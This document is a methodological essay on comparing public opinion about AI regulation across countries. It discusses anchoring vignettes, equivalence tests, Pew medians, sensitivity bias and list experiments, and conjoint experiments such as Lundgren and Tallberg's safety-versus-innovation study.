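| Corrected position | Same as Ben | Same as Ben | Same as Cara |

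The Chinese and Indian respondents gave answers two points apart, but both rated themselves the same as Ben, so they appear to want the same amount of regulation. The Brazilian gave a lower answer than the Chinese respondent but wants stricter rules. Three vignettes create seven possible positions, from below Ana to above Cara, and researchers can compare how each country's respondents are distributed across them.

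The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the invented people. It fails if someone, out of modesty, avoids extreme answers about their own views but not about Cara's. The second, vignette equivalence, is that people everywhere understand each vignette the same way. If a government licence is a formality in one country and a serious obstacle in another, Cara wants less in the first than in the second, and the correction will introduce an error.

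Vignettes also need translating, and three of them would turn one question into four. To save time, a pollster could show them to a random part of the sample and use those answers to estimate how each country uses the scale. The vignettes would also help identify careless respondents, since anyone who thinks Ana wants stricter rules than Cara probably hasn't read the descriptions.

### Forced choices

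Researchers can also ask people to choose between proposals instead of rating them. Someone who would rate two proposals 7 and 6 and someone who would rate them 4 and 3 would both choose the first. For this reason, Lundgren and Tallberg treat their respondents' choices as the main result and use the ratings as a check. The countries rank in nearly the same order by choices as by the gap between ratings for safety and for innovation. This is reassuring because subtracting one rating from the other cancels out a habit of rating everything highly.

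Even with a forced choice, answers from two countries can be compared only if the options mean the same thing in every language and people choose on the merits equally often in each country. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, which is what would happen if about 12% of choices went to the first proposal automatically and the rest ignored the order. Because the survey varied the features at random, these automatic choices don't favour safety or innovation, but they shrink every measured preference by about 12%, and by more in a country where more people choose automatically.

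Inattention is probably too small a problem to explain the largest differences between countries. Replacing innovation with safety in a proposal made people 22 percentage points more likely to choose it in the United Kingdom and 3 points more likely in India. If all the Indian respondents who failed the attention check had chosen at random, the effect among the rest would be about 6 points, still far below the British figure.

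Forced choices also can't replace the question about whether AI requires regulation, because they measure only relative preferences. A public that cares intensely about both safety and innovation can make the same choices as a public that hardly cares about either. Britons' stronger preference for safety over innovation therefore doesn't show that they want more regulation than Indians do.

### The dispute over equivalence tests

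Scalar equivalence often fails when researchers formally test it across many countries at once, and they disagree about what these failures imply. Christian Welzel, a political scientist and vice-president of the World Values Survey Association, is the most prominent critic of the tests. He has a stake in the debate because his association's surveys compare values around the world, but his argument deserves attention.

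Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, first published online in 2021, object to the view that a failed test proves that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. They argue that much of the failure comes from the arithmetic of scales with a fixed top and bottom. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible standard deviation is:

√( (7 − average) × (average − 1) )

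On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible standard deviation is 3.0 when the average answer is 4, but only 1.7 when the average is 6.5, because most people must then be near the top. Answers that hardly vary can't rise and fall together much, so the estimated loadings change even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. Two countries can therefore fail a test for equal loadings simply because one is much more supportive than the other.

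However, the limits of the scale don't explain the narrow spread of Chinese answers on AI regulation. The British average was almost the same as the Chinese one, so both were about equally far from the top of the scale, but the British standard deviation was nearly 50% larger.

Welzel prefers to judge a measure by whether it relates to other things as theory predicts. In a reply published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complains that researchers discard useful measures because the questions don't fit together neatly, despite the measures' strong "external linkages". For example, if an index of support for AI regulation were higher in countries that later passed strict AI laws, Welzel could count this in the index's favour even if it had failed an equivalence test.

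The survey researcher Maksim Rudnev had criticised this position in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), answering no to the question in his title. He had tried to test the index of self-expression values, one of the best known in the field, but the countries differed so much that his statistical models never reached a solution.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One objection concerns how the questions relate to what they measure. In a reflective measure, an underlying opinion causes the answers, so people who want strict rules should tend to support both licences and inspections. In a formative measure, the researcher defines the index as the sum of its parts, much as a price index adds up the cost of bread and rent,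 and the parts needn't correlate. Welzel and his colleagues treat values as formative, which would make the usual tests irrelevant. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for this and ignores how much harder a formative measure is to validate.

In reply, *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) claims to show, with a mathematical proof and an empirical example, that failed tests are an artefact of differing averages on closed scales.

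Welzel and his colleagues are right that a failed test can't by itself show that people misunderstood the questions. But this doesn't establish that the averages are comparable, because a response style can also produce external linkages. Suppose that people in poorer countries agree more with any statement and that poorer countries also have fewer AI laws. Agreement that AI requires regulation would then be higher where there are fewer laws, even if people in all the countries wanted the same amount of regulation. A researcher could mistakenly conclude that weak laws create a demand for stronger ones.

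Neither side's method can establish whether Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison is valid, because factor analysis needs several questions about the same opinion, and seven countries are too few for a convincing test of external linkages. The safest conclusion is that people in all seven countries lean towards regulation on average, but the order of countries with similar averages, such as China and the United Kingdom, is uncertain.

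### Averages over changing sets of countries

Pollsters often summarise results from many countries with a median, the middle value when the results are put in order. Pew Research Center reported that in 2025 a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In 2026 the medians were 34% for the EU, 35% for the United States and 43% for China. These medians alone do not show that trust in the EU fell by 19 points in a year, or that trust in China rose by 16 points and overtook trust in the other two.

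The 2025 and 2026 figures can't show how opinion changed within any country, because none of the 12 countries where Pew Research Center asked the question in 2026 was in the 2025 survey. The 2025 survey included nine EU members and many other rich countries, while the 2026 survey covered no EU members and mostly middle-income countries.

The 2025 data alone show how much the choice of countries matters. Nine of the 25 countries were middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The middle row of the table gives the medians for these nine, calculated from Pew Research Center's results for each country.

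| Countries | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 countries, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| The nine middle-income countries among them, 2025 | 42% | 50% | 39% |
| Twelve other countries, 2026 | 34% | 35% | 43% |

Leaving out the 16 richer countries lowers the EU's median by 11 points and raises China's by 12, even though no one's opinion has changed. These shifts equal more than half of the EU's apparent loss and three quarters of China's apparent gain.

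The American figures could mislead in the opposite way. Medians of 37% in 2025 and 35% in 2026 suggest that trust in the United States was stable. If the 2025 median covers only the nine middle-income countries, trust seems to have fallen from 50% to 35%. Neither comparison measures a change in opinion, because answers from Thais and Peruvians in 2026 can't show whether Kenyans and Mexicans have changed their views since 2025.

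A median of a few countries can also change a lot when one country is dropped. Among the nine, trust in China was 39% in the middle country, Argentina, and 57% in the next one up, South Africa. Without Brazil, the median would be halfway between these two, at 48% instead of 39%. Pew's median for 12 countries likewise depends on the two in the middle.

A low level of trust in the EU can reflect uncertainty rather than distrust. In Argentina, 31% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 35% didn't and 34% weren't sure, while in Greece only 4% weren't sure. A set of countries where people know little about the EU will therefore have a lower median share who trust it, even if those with an opinion are just as favourable as those elsewhere.

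To measure a trend, Pew would have to ask the same question in the same countries in both years. It could keep a core of ten countries in every survey and rotate the others. It would then report the change within each core country, followed by the median of those changes. With an effective sample of 1,000 people per country each year, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points for the change in one country and 1.4 points for the average change across all ten.

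This design also reduces the problem of equivalence. If people in a country use the scale in the same way in both years, the intercept drops out of the comparison:

change in average answer = loading × change in average opinion

Researchers who only want to know whether trust rose or fell in Kenya don't need Kenyans to use the scale as Germans do. A habit of giving high answers raises both years' results equally, so it doesn't affect the change between them. Researchers would need equal loadings in the two countries to say that trust rose more in Kenya than in Germany.

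The interview mode and the translation must also stay the same. Mohler and colleagues report that new translations in later rounds of the World Values Survey made it impossible to analyse trends in some countries. A pollster who finds a better Hindi word for "regulate" can avoid this by testing the old and new wordings in a split ballot for one year, then subtracting the difference between their results from any later change.

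## Trust and candour in answering

In 2026, Pew Research Center found that about eight in ten adults in Pakistan and Bangladesh trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with roughly four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Even with perfect translations, this gap could have several causes. Pakistanis may have more faith in their government as a regulator. Pakistanis who distrust institutions may have refused to be interviewed. And some who took part may have hidden their doubts about the government.

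Each explanation involves a different kind of trust. The question is about trust in a regulator, but people also need some trust in a survey before they take part, and they need to feel safe before they answer truthfully.

### Trust in a regulator

People who view a foreign power favourably can be much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 57% of Peruvians who viewed China favourably trusted it to do so, compared with 26% of those who viewed it unfavourably.

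The question probably measures views of AI regulation to some extent, since a quarter of the Peruvians who dislike China still trust it to regulate AI, and 43% of those who like China didn't say they trust it to do so. But the answers can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the share of Peruvians who like China rises from 50% to 70% after a popular trade deal. If the people who come to like China answer like those who already did, trust in China to regulate AI will rise from about 42% to 48%, even though nobody has learned anything about Chinese AI rules.

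People can reasonably judge a regulator by its general reputation. For example, someone who has never read the EU's AI law can make a reasonable guess about it from the EU's other laws. A pollster could still isolate the trust that is specific to AI by asking a random half of the sample about regulating medicines instead. If the same 57% and 26% trusted China to regulate medicines, the AI question would not be measuring anything specific to AI.

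Trust also rises with awareness of AI. Among Sri Lankans who have heard or read a lot about AI, 76% trust the EU to regulate it, compared with 44% of those who have heard less. But people who have heard less are more often unsure, which could account for the whole gap. For example, if 42% of the less aware group were unsure and 14% distrusted the EU, while everyone in the more aware group had an opinion, then about 76% of those with an opinion would trust the EU in both groups.

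*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports an American survey of 2,000 adults on a panel run by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in March and April 2025. The survey asked people to choose between types of institution instead of rating countries one by one. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of having a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10.

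When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". More than half of the rest chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. This is a little surprising, because 72% of respondents had rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6.

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to favour an international body. Each extra point on the importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, compared with 12% for the US government. It lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%.

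The survey doesn't show what kind of international body Americans have in mind. "Multinational partnership" could mean an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or a jointly funded laboratory modelled on CERN, both of which Sargent and colleagues discuss. Operating AI is also different from overseeing it. Someone who wants companies to run the systems and a federal agency to inspect them could reasonably have chosen any of three answers.

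Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion. Some people may have chosen it because they distrust every institution on the list, which is a strong opinion about what the survey was trying to measure. Separate options for "not sure" and "I trust none of these" would have distinguished these people from those with no opinion.

### Trust in the survey

People who distrust institutions have a reason to refuse a survey, especially if they suspect the government is behind it. Suppose half of a country's adults trust the government to regulate AI. If 3.6% of them take part but only 2.4% of the other half do, the response rate is 3% and 60% of respondents trust the government.

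More generally:

reported trust = t × r / (t × r + 1 − t)

Here t is the true share of adults who trust the government, and r is how many times as likely they are to take part as everyone else. In the example, r is 1.5. If r differs between countries, refusals can reverse the countries' ranking on trust. Suppose true trust is 40% in a country where r is 2, and 50% in a country where r is 1.2. Measured trust will be 57% in the less trusting country and 55% in the more trusting one.

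The true size of r is hard to determine, but voting offers a rough comparison because turnout is officially recorded. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, cite a 1952 American election study in which 74% of respondents said they had voted, although turnout was only 63%. If everyone told the truth, voters must have been about 1.7 times as likely as non-voters to take part in the study.

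The true ratio was probably lower. Recent studies that match respondents to official voter files conclude that false answers are a major cause of such gaps. Trust in AI regulators may also affect survey participation less than interest in voting does. But even a ratio of 1.2 would make 50% trust appear to be about 55%, an error more than twice the usual margin for 2,000 interviews.

People's beliefs about who sponsors a survey can also affect the results. Blair and colleagues show that respondents to the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, disagree widely about who sponsors it. Someone who thinks the government sent the interviewer may refuse to take part or give an answer that seems safe. If that person distrusts the government, either reaction makes the public look more trusting than it is.

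### When people hide their opinions

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for misreporting one's opinion because of who may be listening. For example, a man who thinks his government is incompetent to regulate AI might tell a pollster that he trusts it, because an official might see his answer. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, he has an opinion and hides it.

Blair and colleagues use the broader term sensitivity bias, which also covers answers that people change out of embarrassment. They argue that it occurs only if four conditions hold. The respondent has to have someone in mind who might judge the answer, believe that this person or organisation could learn the answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect a bad consequence from giving a different one. The consequence can range from an awkward moment with an interviewer to prison.

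A promise of anonymity addresses only the second condition, and only for people who believe it. Some members of online panels may doubt it, because panel members usually give the company their contact details so that it can pay them.

### List experiments

A list experiment lets people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone. Suppose a pollster shows a random half of the sample four items (neighbours, doctors, advertisements and weather forecasts) and asks how many they trust, but not which ones. The other half sees the same list plus a fifth item, "the government to regulate AI".

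If the average is 2.1 items in the first half of the sample and 2.6 in the second, the extra item shown to the second half must account for the difference of 0.5, so an estimated 50% of people trust the government to regulate AI. If 70% say they trust it when asked directly, the direct question overstates trust by 20 points. Someone who answers "three" does not reveal whether the government was one of them.

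This privacy makes the estimates much less precise. Only half the sample sees the item being studied, and differences in how many of the other items people trust add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, the standard error is typically about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The margins of error are therefore about 8 and 2 points, respectively. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

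A slightly biased direct question can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased list experiment. According to the *Errata* to the article, the list experiment is the better choice only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or more than 3.9 points with 2,000. Comparing countries is harder still, because with 2,000 respondents in each of two countries, the margin of error on the difference between their list estimates is about 11 points. A survey could easily miss a real 10-point gap in trust.

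The method also assumes that people count the sensitive item honestly. Someone who trusts everything on the list might not, because answering "five" would reveal their opinion. A second assumption is that adding an item doesn't change how people count the others. This fails if, for example, a respondent reads a longer list less carefully and reports too low a number.

*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, by Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues, reports signs of such undercounting in Russia. In list experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, Vladimir Putin appeared 10 to 20 points less popular than in opinion polls. The researchers also ran placebo lists, whose extra item shouldn't be sensitive. In one, described by PONARS Eurasia, support for the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro was nine points lower than in a direct question, although Russians had little reason to lie about him. Gehlbach and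 colleagues therefore call their findings on Putin ambiguous.

### How much people overstate support for a government

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases to see how large sensitivity bias usually is. Across 21 studies, direct questions overstated support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 21. Across 13 studies, they understated opposition to such regimes by an average of 8 points. The average bias was too small to distinguish from zero for racial, religious and sexual prejudice, where one might expect people to lie.

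The size of the bias varies a lot between settings. Based on the 21 studies, the middle half of biases in support for authoritarian regimes should lie between about 4.5 and 24 points, so a pollster can't just subtract 14 points from every figure on trust in an authoritarian government.

China is the most important case for AI surveys, and estimates of candour there disagree. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) reports a 2018 online survey of 1,602 people, along with earlier results from the political scientist Wenfang Tang, who interviewed a national sample face to face. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) uses a web survey with four questions on support for the regime. A later study by Carter, Carter and Schick found that direct questions overstate support for the Chinese Communist Party by up to 28.5 points, according to the University of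 Southern California's Dornsife College.

| Study in China | Subject | Direct question | List experiment | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
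| Robinson and Tannenberg | Four measures of regime support | – | – | 16 to 22 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Support for the Communist Party | – | – | Up to 28.5 |

Nicholson and Huang cite 25 points for the version of Robinson and Tannenberg's study published in 2019, so estimates vary even within one research project.

Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. In Nicholson and Huang's list experiment, the 95% interval for trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%. It includes the 90.4% from the direct question, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated.

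Undercounting on the longer lists could also inflate the estimates. If it were as common in China as in the Russian placebo experiment, about 9 points of each online estimate would be an artefact, and Nicholson and Huang's figure for the central government would fall from 13.7 points to about 5. However, USC Dornsife notes that many people worry about surveillance even in a list experiment. If they hide their opinions there too, the true overstatement is larger than the estimates.

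Chinese respondents probably overstate their support for the central government, but it is unclear whether they do so by 5 points or by more than 20. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Wealthy and young city dwellers are also easy to find on online panels, so web surveys on AI may be more vulnerable to it than interviews with a cross-section of the country.

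People may overstate their trust in government for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that respondents who tend to adapt their behaviour to impress others were more likely to overstate trust in the central government. These respondents may be following a norm of respect for authority, which could lead them to praise the government even if they felt safe.

### Which questions about AI are sensitive

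Few people risk punishment for their opinion on safety tests for chatbots. Questions about AI governance become sensitive mainly when they ask people to judge their own government. The table applies the four conditions to some common questions. Its entries are judgements, because measuring the bias would require list experiments on AI regulation.

| Question | Where it is likely to be sensitive | Likely distortion |
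|---|---|---|
| Do you trust your government to regulate AI? | Countries that punish critics of the government | Too much trust |
| Should the police use AI to monitor public places? | The same countries, and most of all for groups the police target | Too much support |
| Should the government or companies regulate AI? | The same countries, if the government claims this role for itself | Too much support for the government |
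| Does AI require regulation? | Mildly in China, where the government already regulates AI | Slightly too much agreement |
| Do you trust a rival power to regulate AI? | Countries in open conflict with that power | Too little trust |
| Should companies pause the training of more powerful models? | Few countries, but perhaps among employees of AI companies | Small, in either direction |

Pew did not ask people in China its question about AI regulators in 2025 or 2026, so its results avoid the clearest risk of guarded answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey did cover China. The preference it found there for government over firms deserves more caution than the same preference would in Germany, because Chinese respondents who are being careful would give the same answer as those who sincerely prefer the government.

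Embarrassment can affect answers in democracies too. Respondents may not admit to fearing that AI will destroy humanity, in case they sound alarmist, or to wanting no rules at all, in case they sound reckless. An interviewer's presence could add to this embarrassment. But Blair and colleagues found small biases in answers about prejudice, which suggests that embarrassment about AI won't usually distort a result by much.

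### Democracy and acceptance of AI

Questions about AI itself are harder to classify. In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) combined the University of Melbourne's 47-country survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. They found that people in less democratic countries accept AI more readily, consider it more trustworthy and trust it more.

The table shows how much a country's average answer changes when its democracy score is one point higher. The controls include age, education, national income and how much people know about AI.

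| Attitude | Democracy score alone | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.173 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.044 (not significant) |

The controls remove about 60% to 75% of the association, so most of it may come from differences in who lives in these countries and how familiar they are with AI. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest several reasons for the rest. People who live with opaque government decisions may get used to decisions they can't check, including those of an AI system. They may also learn to defer to authority or to defend the institutions they live under. All of these would be real differences in attitude, even if their causes are regrettable.

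Caution in answering is a rival explanation. Tannenberg (2022) warns in *The autocratic bias* that a question can be sensitive in an autocratic country and harmless in a democratic one, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. If a government promotes AI as a national achievement, its citizens may hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust AI. Kiss and Rosa-García list four caveats to their findings, including the use of online panels, but not a lack of candour.

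A rough calculation suggests how much of the difference between countries caution could explain. On the seven-point scale for trustworthiness, a five-point difference in democracy scores goes with a gap of about 0.87 points without controls and 0.34 with them. Suppose that questions about AI were as sensitive as questions about an authoritarian regime, so that 14% of people in the less democratic country gave a higher answer than they believed. Each of them would have to raise their answer by about 2.4 points to produce the smaller gap, which is possible, but by 6.2 points to produce the larger one, which is impossible because the top and bottom of the scale are only six points apart.

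Caution alone therefore can't plausibly explain the raw association, but it could explain much of what remains after the controls. Even this overstates the likely effect of caution, because whether an AI system gives accurate answers is surely a safer subject than whether the ruling party governs well. The association also persists when Kiss and Rosa-García leave out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, where fear of the authorities is an obvious concern. A real difference in attitudes seems more likely to explain most of the remaining gap, although response styles could also contribute.

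A new survey could test this by asking about different operators of the same technology. If people in less democratic countries are hiding their doubts out of fear, they should exaggerate their acceptance of AI run by their own government much more than that of a foreign company's chatbot. If they are more enthusiastic about AI, they should be more accepting of both. Greater acceptance of government AI alone would still be ambiguous, because some people trust their government. The pollster would then need a list experiment, which with 2,000 respondents per country could reliably detect only widespread falsification.

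## Experiments that make people choose between policy goals

Survey respondents can agree that AI requires regulation without having to give anything up. The average answer across the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed was 5.3 on the 7-point scale, but a person who would accept slower medical research in return for safer AI can give the same answer as one who wouldn't give up anything. To tell these people apart, researchers have to make them choose between two things they may want.

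A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between policy proposals whose features vary at random. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed political scientists how to estimate the effect of each feature separately, with examples on voting and immigration.

### Nine choices per person

Lundgren and Tallberg gave their invented proposals three features with two levels each.

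| Feature | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

These make eight possible proposals. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the subjects in random order. A short text introduced the benefits and risks of AI in each subject. The workplace text, for example, mentioned productivity and economic growth as well as lost jobs.

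Real laws combine several features. If every safety law came from a government and every innovation law from an industry group, nobody could tell whether a law was popular because of its purpose or its source. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the features independently, so their safety proposals came from governments and firms equally often. Any difference in popularity between safety and innovation proposals, beyond what chance would produce, must therefore come from their purpose.

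The survey software never paired two identical proposals. Of the seven proposals that could appear beside a given safety proposal, four aimed at innovation and three also aimed at safety. So in 43% of the pairs, respondents could not express a preference between the two goals.

### From choices to an average effect

Suppose the proposals had only two features, purpose and author. There are then four possible proposals and six possible pairs. An invented respondent answers all six:

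| Pair | Proposal A | Proposal B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, government | Safety, firms | A |
| 2 | Safety, government | Innovation, government | A |
| 3 | Safety, government | Innovation, firms | A |
| 4 | Safety, firms | Innovation, government | B |
| 5 | Safety, firms | Innovation, firms | A |
| 6 | Innovation, government | Innovation, firms | A |

The marginal mean of a feature level is the share of proposals containing it that people choose. Safety appears in six proposals, including both in pair 1, and the respondent chooses four of them. Its marginal mean is therefore 67%, while innovation's is 33%. Government has a marginal mean of 83% and firms 17%.

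The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in a proposal's chance of being chosen when one feature switches from one level to the other, averaged over the other features, the competing proposals and the respondents. In a design like this one, it equals the difference between two marginal means:

AMCE of safety = marginal mean of safety − marginal mean of innovation = 67% − 33% = 33 points (after rounding)

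The AMCE of government is 67 points. This respondent wants both safety and government control, since they choose safety in pairs 2 and 5 and government in pairs 1 and 6. In pair 4 they can have only one of the two, and they choose government. The AMCE therefore measures both which level of a feature people prefer and how much that feature matters compared with the others.

An AMCE can't reach 100 points in such an experiment, because people often see two proposals with the same purpose. In Lundgren and Tallberg's design, a person who always chose safety over innovation would have an AMCE of four sevenths, or 57 points. Their results are easier to interpret after a conversion:

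share choosing safety when the two proposals differ on it = 50% + 7/8 × AMCE

### What respondents chose

Across the seven countries, aiming at safety increased a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 points each for government authority and international rules. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. In the corresponding comparisons for government authority and international rules, people chose each about 53% of the time.

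The table gives the average effects by country. A negative number means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks an effect that isn't statistically significant. The second column uses the conversion formula.

| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Chose safety when the proposals differed on it | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
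| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 53% | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety, but the weighted effects in China and India aren't statistically significant. China's p-value is 0.072, which means chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time.

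China's margin of error is only about 1.4 points, so the average preference there is close to zero whether or not it is significant. Chinese respondents may still care about the choice, since the average would also be near zero if half of them strongly preferred safety and the other half preferred innovation just as strongly. India's margin is about 3.2 points, so the true effect there could be zero or as high as 6 points.

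Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India value technology-driven growth more highly. They cite earlier comparative research, including Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022), to support the point that people in countries at earlier stages of development give economic considerations more weight when judging AI. Brazil and South Africa fit this explanation less well, since respondents in both clearly preferred safety.

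Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by government. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute both results to China and the US being the leading AI powers. This is plausible because a leading country has more to lose from shared limits, but two countries are too few to establish it.

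Respondents chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, but this doesn't favour either goal because safety appeared first as often as second. The order of the subjects seems a bigger problem for the finding that people prefer government to firms. Compared with the first subject, that preference was 4.0 points larger in the second and 2.9 points larger in the third. Since the average across all three was 2.9 points, the preference in the first must have been only about half a point. People may have formed an opinion on private self-regulation as they went along, or needed practice to notice the feature. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order, so it is less likely to be a product of the experiment.

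### Popular and unpopular packages

Lundgren and Tallberg also use the average effects to predict support for each of the eight packages. A safety package with government authority and international rules has a 59% chance of being chosen. The opposite package, innovation with self-regulation by firms and national rules, has a 41% chance. Every safety package ranks above every innovation package because the effect of safety is larger than the other two effects combined.

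The most popular package resembles the EU's approach and the least popular resembles that of the United States, so Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that AI governance is "systematically misaligned" with what citizens want. But their statistical model gives the most popular package an average rating of 4.8 and the least popular 4.5, on a scale where 4 is neutral. These ratings suggest that a government that chose the least popular package would disappoint people a little, but that most of them wouldn't necessarily oppose it.

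### Average effects and majorities

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that a positive average effect for safety does not necessarily mean that most people prefer it, even if everyone answers rationally.

The table applies their argument to five invented people, using the four proposals from the earlier example.

| Rank | Three people | Two people |
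|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innovation, government | Safety, government |
| 2 | Safety, government | Safety, firms |
| 3 | Innovation, firms | Innovation, government |
| 4 | Safety, firms | Innovation, firms |

The three people in the majority care most about having government in charge and slightly prefer innovation to safety. The other two care most about safety. If all five compare all six pairs, the AMCE of safety is −33 points for each person in the majority and +67 points for each person in the minority. The average is:

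(3 × −33.3 + 2 × 66.7) / 5 = +6.7 points

Three out of five people mildly prefer innovation to safety when two proposals are otherwise the same. Safety still makes a proposal more popular on average, because the other two care about it intensely.

*Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces an example from Abramson and colleagues with five voters and candidates who differ by gender and party. Three of the voters prefer men whatever the candidates' party, but being a man lowers a candidate's average chance of being chosen by 6.7 percentage points.

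Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom introduced the AMCE, defend it as a measure of votes. If the five people in the example voted on randomly paired proposals, safety proposals would receive 53.3% of the votes on average and innovation proposals 46.7%. A party that did not know what its rival would propose could therefore expect more votes by choosing safety, even though a majority of the group prefers innovation on that question alone.

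Giving more weight to strong preferences makes sense. Almost everyone might prefer an AI agency with a short name to one with a long name if nothing else differed, but hardly anyone would choose a law on that basis. Counting the people who prefer each option would show an overwhelming majority for short names, while the AMCE would correctly be close to zero.

According to Imai, the two sides agree about what the AMCE measures and disagree only about how useful it is for studying elections. He thinks its usefulness depends on the application. For AI governance, the AMCE can help a government decide which features to put into a package, but it doesn't show what most people want.

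Such a headline could be misleading even if all of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents answered consistently, because most of them could prefer innovation to safety. A person who always decides based on safety contributes +57 points to the average. A person who prefers innovation but uses it only to break ties between otherwise identical proposals contributes −14 points, because only one pair in seven differs on purpose alone. If 37.5% of people were of the first kind and 62.5% of the second, the average effect would be 12.5 points, the same as Lundgren and Tallberg found.

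The published average is therefore compatible with a majority of up to 62.5% for innovation. This is an extreme case, and nothing in the results suggests that opinion is divided so neatly. But even in Germany, where the effect was 21 points, a bare majority for innovation is arithmetically possible. In the United Kingdom the limit is 49%, which narrowly rules out a majority if we ignore the margin of error.

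Imai notes that the dispute would disappear if the features and the respondents' characteristics didn't interact. In this experiment, the features hardly interact with each other. Safety adds only 1.3 points more to government proposals than to those from firms, and chance could explain that difference. Showing people more government proposals would therefore barely have changed the average effect of safety, so de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai's concern that an average effect depends on the mix of other features in the proposals matters little here.

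However, the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of these.

Lundgren and Tallberg could largely settle the question with data they already have. In about 18,300 of their 128,151 pairs, the two proposals differed only in whether they aimed at safety or innovation. The share who chose safety in those pairs would estimate how many people prefer it when everything else is equal. Careless answers would pull the share towards 50%, but they wouldn't turn a minority into a majority. This count is feasible because the proposals have only three features. If they had eight two-level features, one pair in 255 would differ on a given feature alone, and a researcher would need to rely on a statistical model of people's preferences instead.

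### What "safety" and "innovation" leave out

Every proposal involved some regulation, so respondents couldn't choose to have none. More importantly, the proposals gave no quantities. Someone who chose safety didn't learn how many accidents it would prevent or which inventions it would delay. One respondent may have pictured a large gain in safety for a small loss of innovation, and another the reverse. Their choices show which goal they find more important in general, but a government has to decide whether a particular test is worth a particular delay.

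A conjoint experiment can measure how much of one goal people would give up for another if its features include amounts, such as months of delay. Suppose that requiring independent tests before release makes a proposal 15 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and that each month of delay makes it 1 point less likely. Requiring the tests would then make a proposal more popular on average only if they delayed release by less than 15 months. This calculation assumes that the twelfth month of delay matters as much as the first, which the researcher could check by including delays of several lengths.

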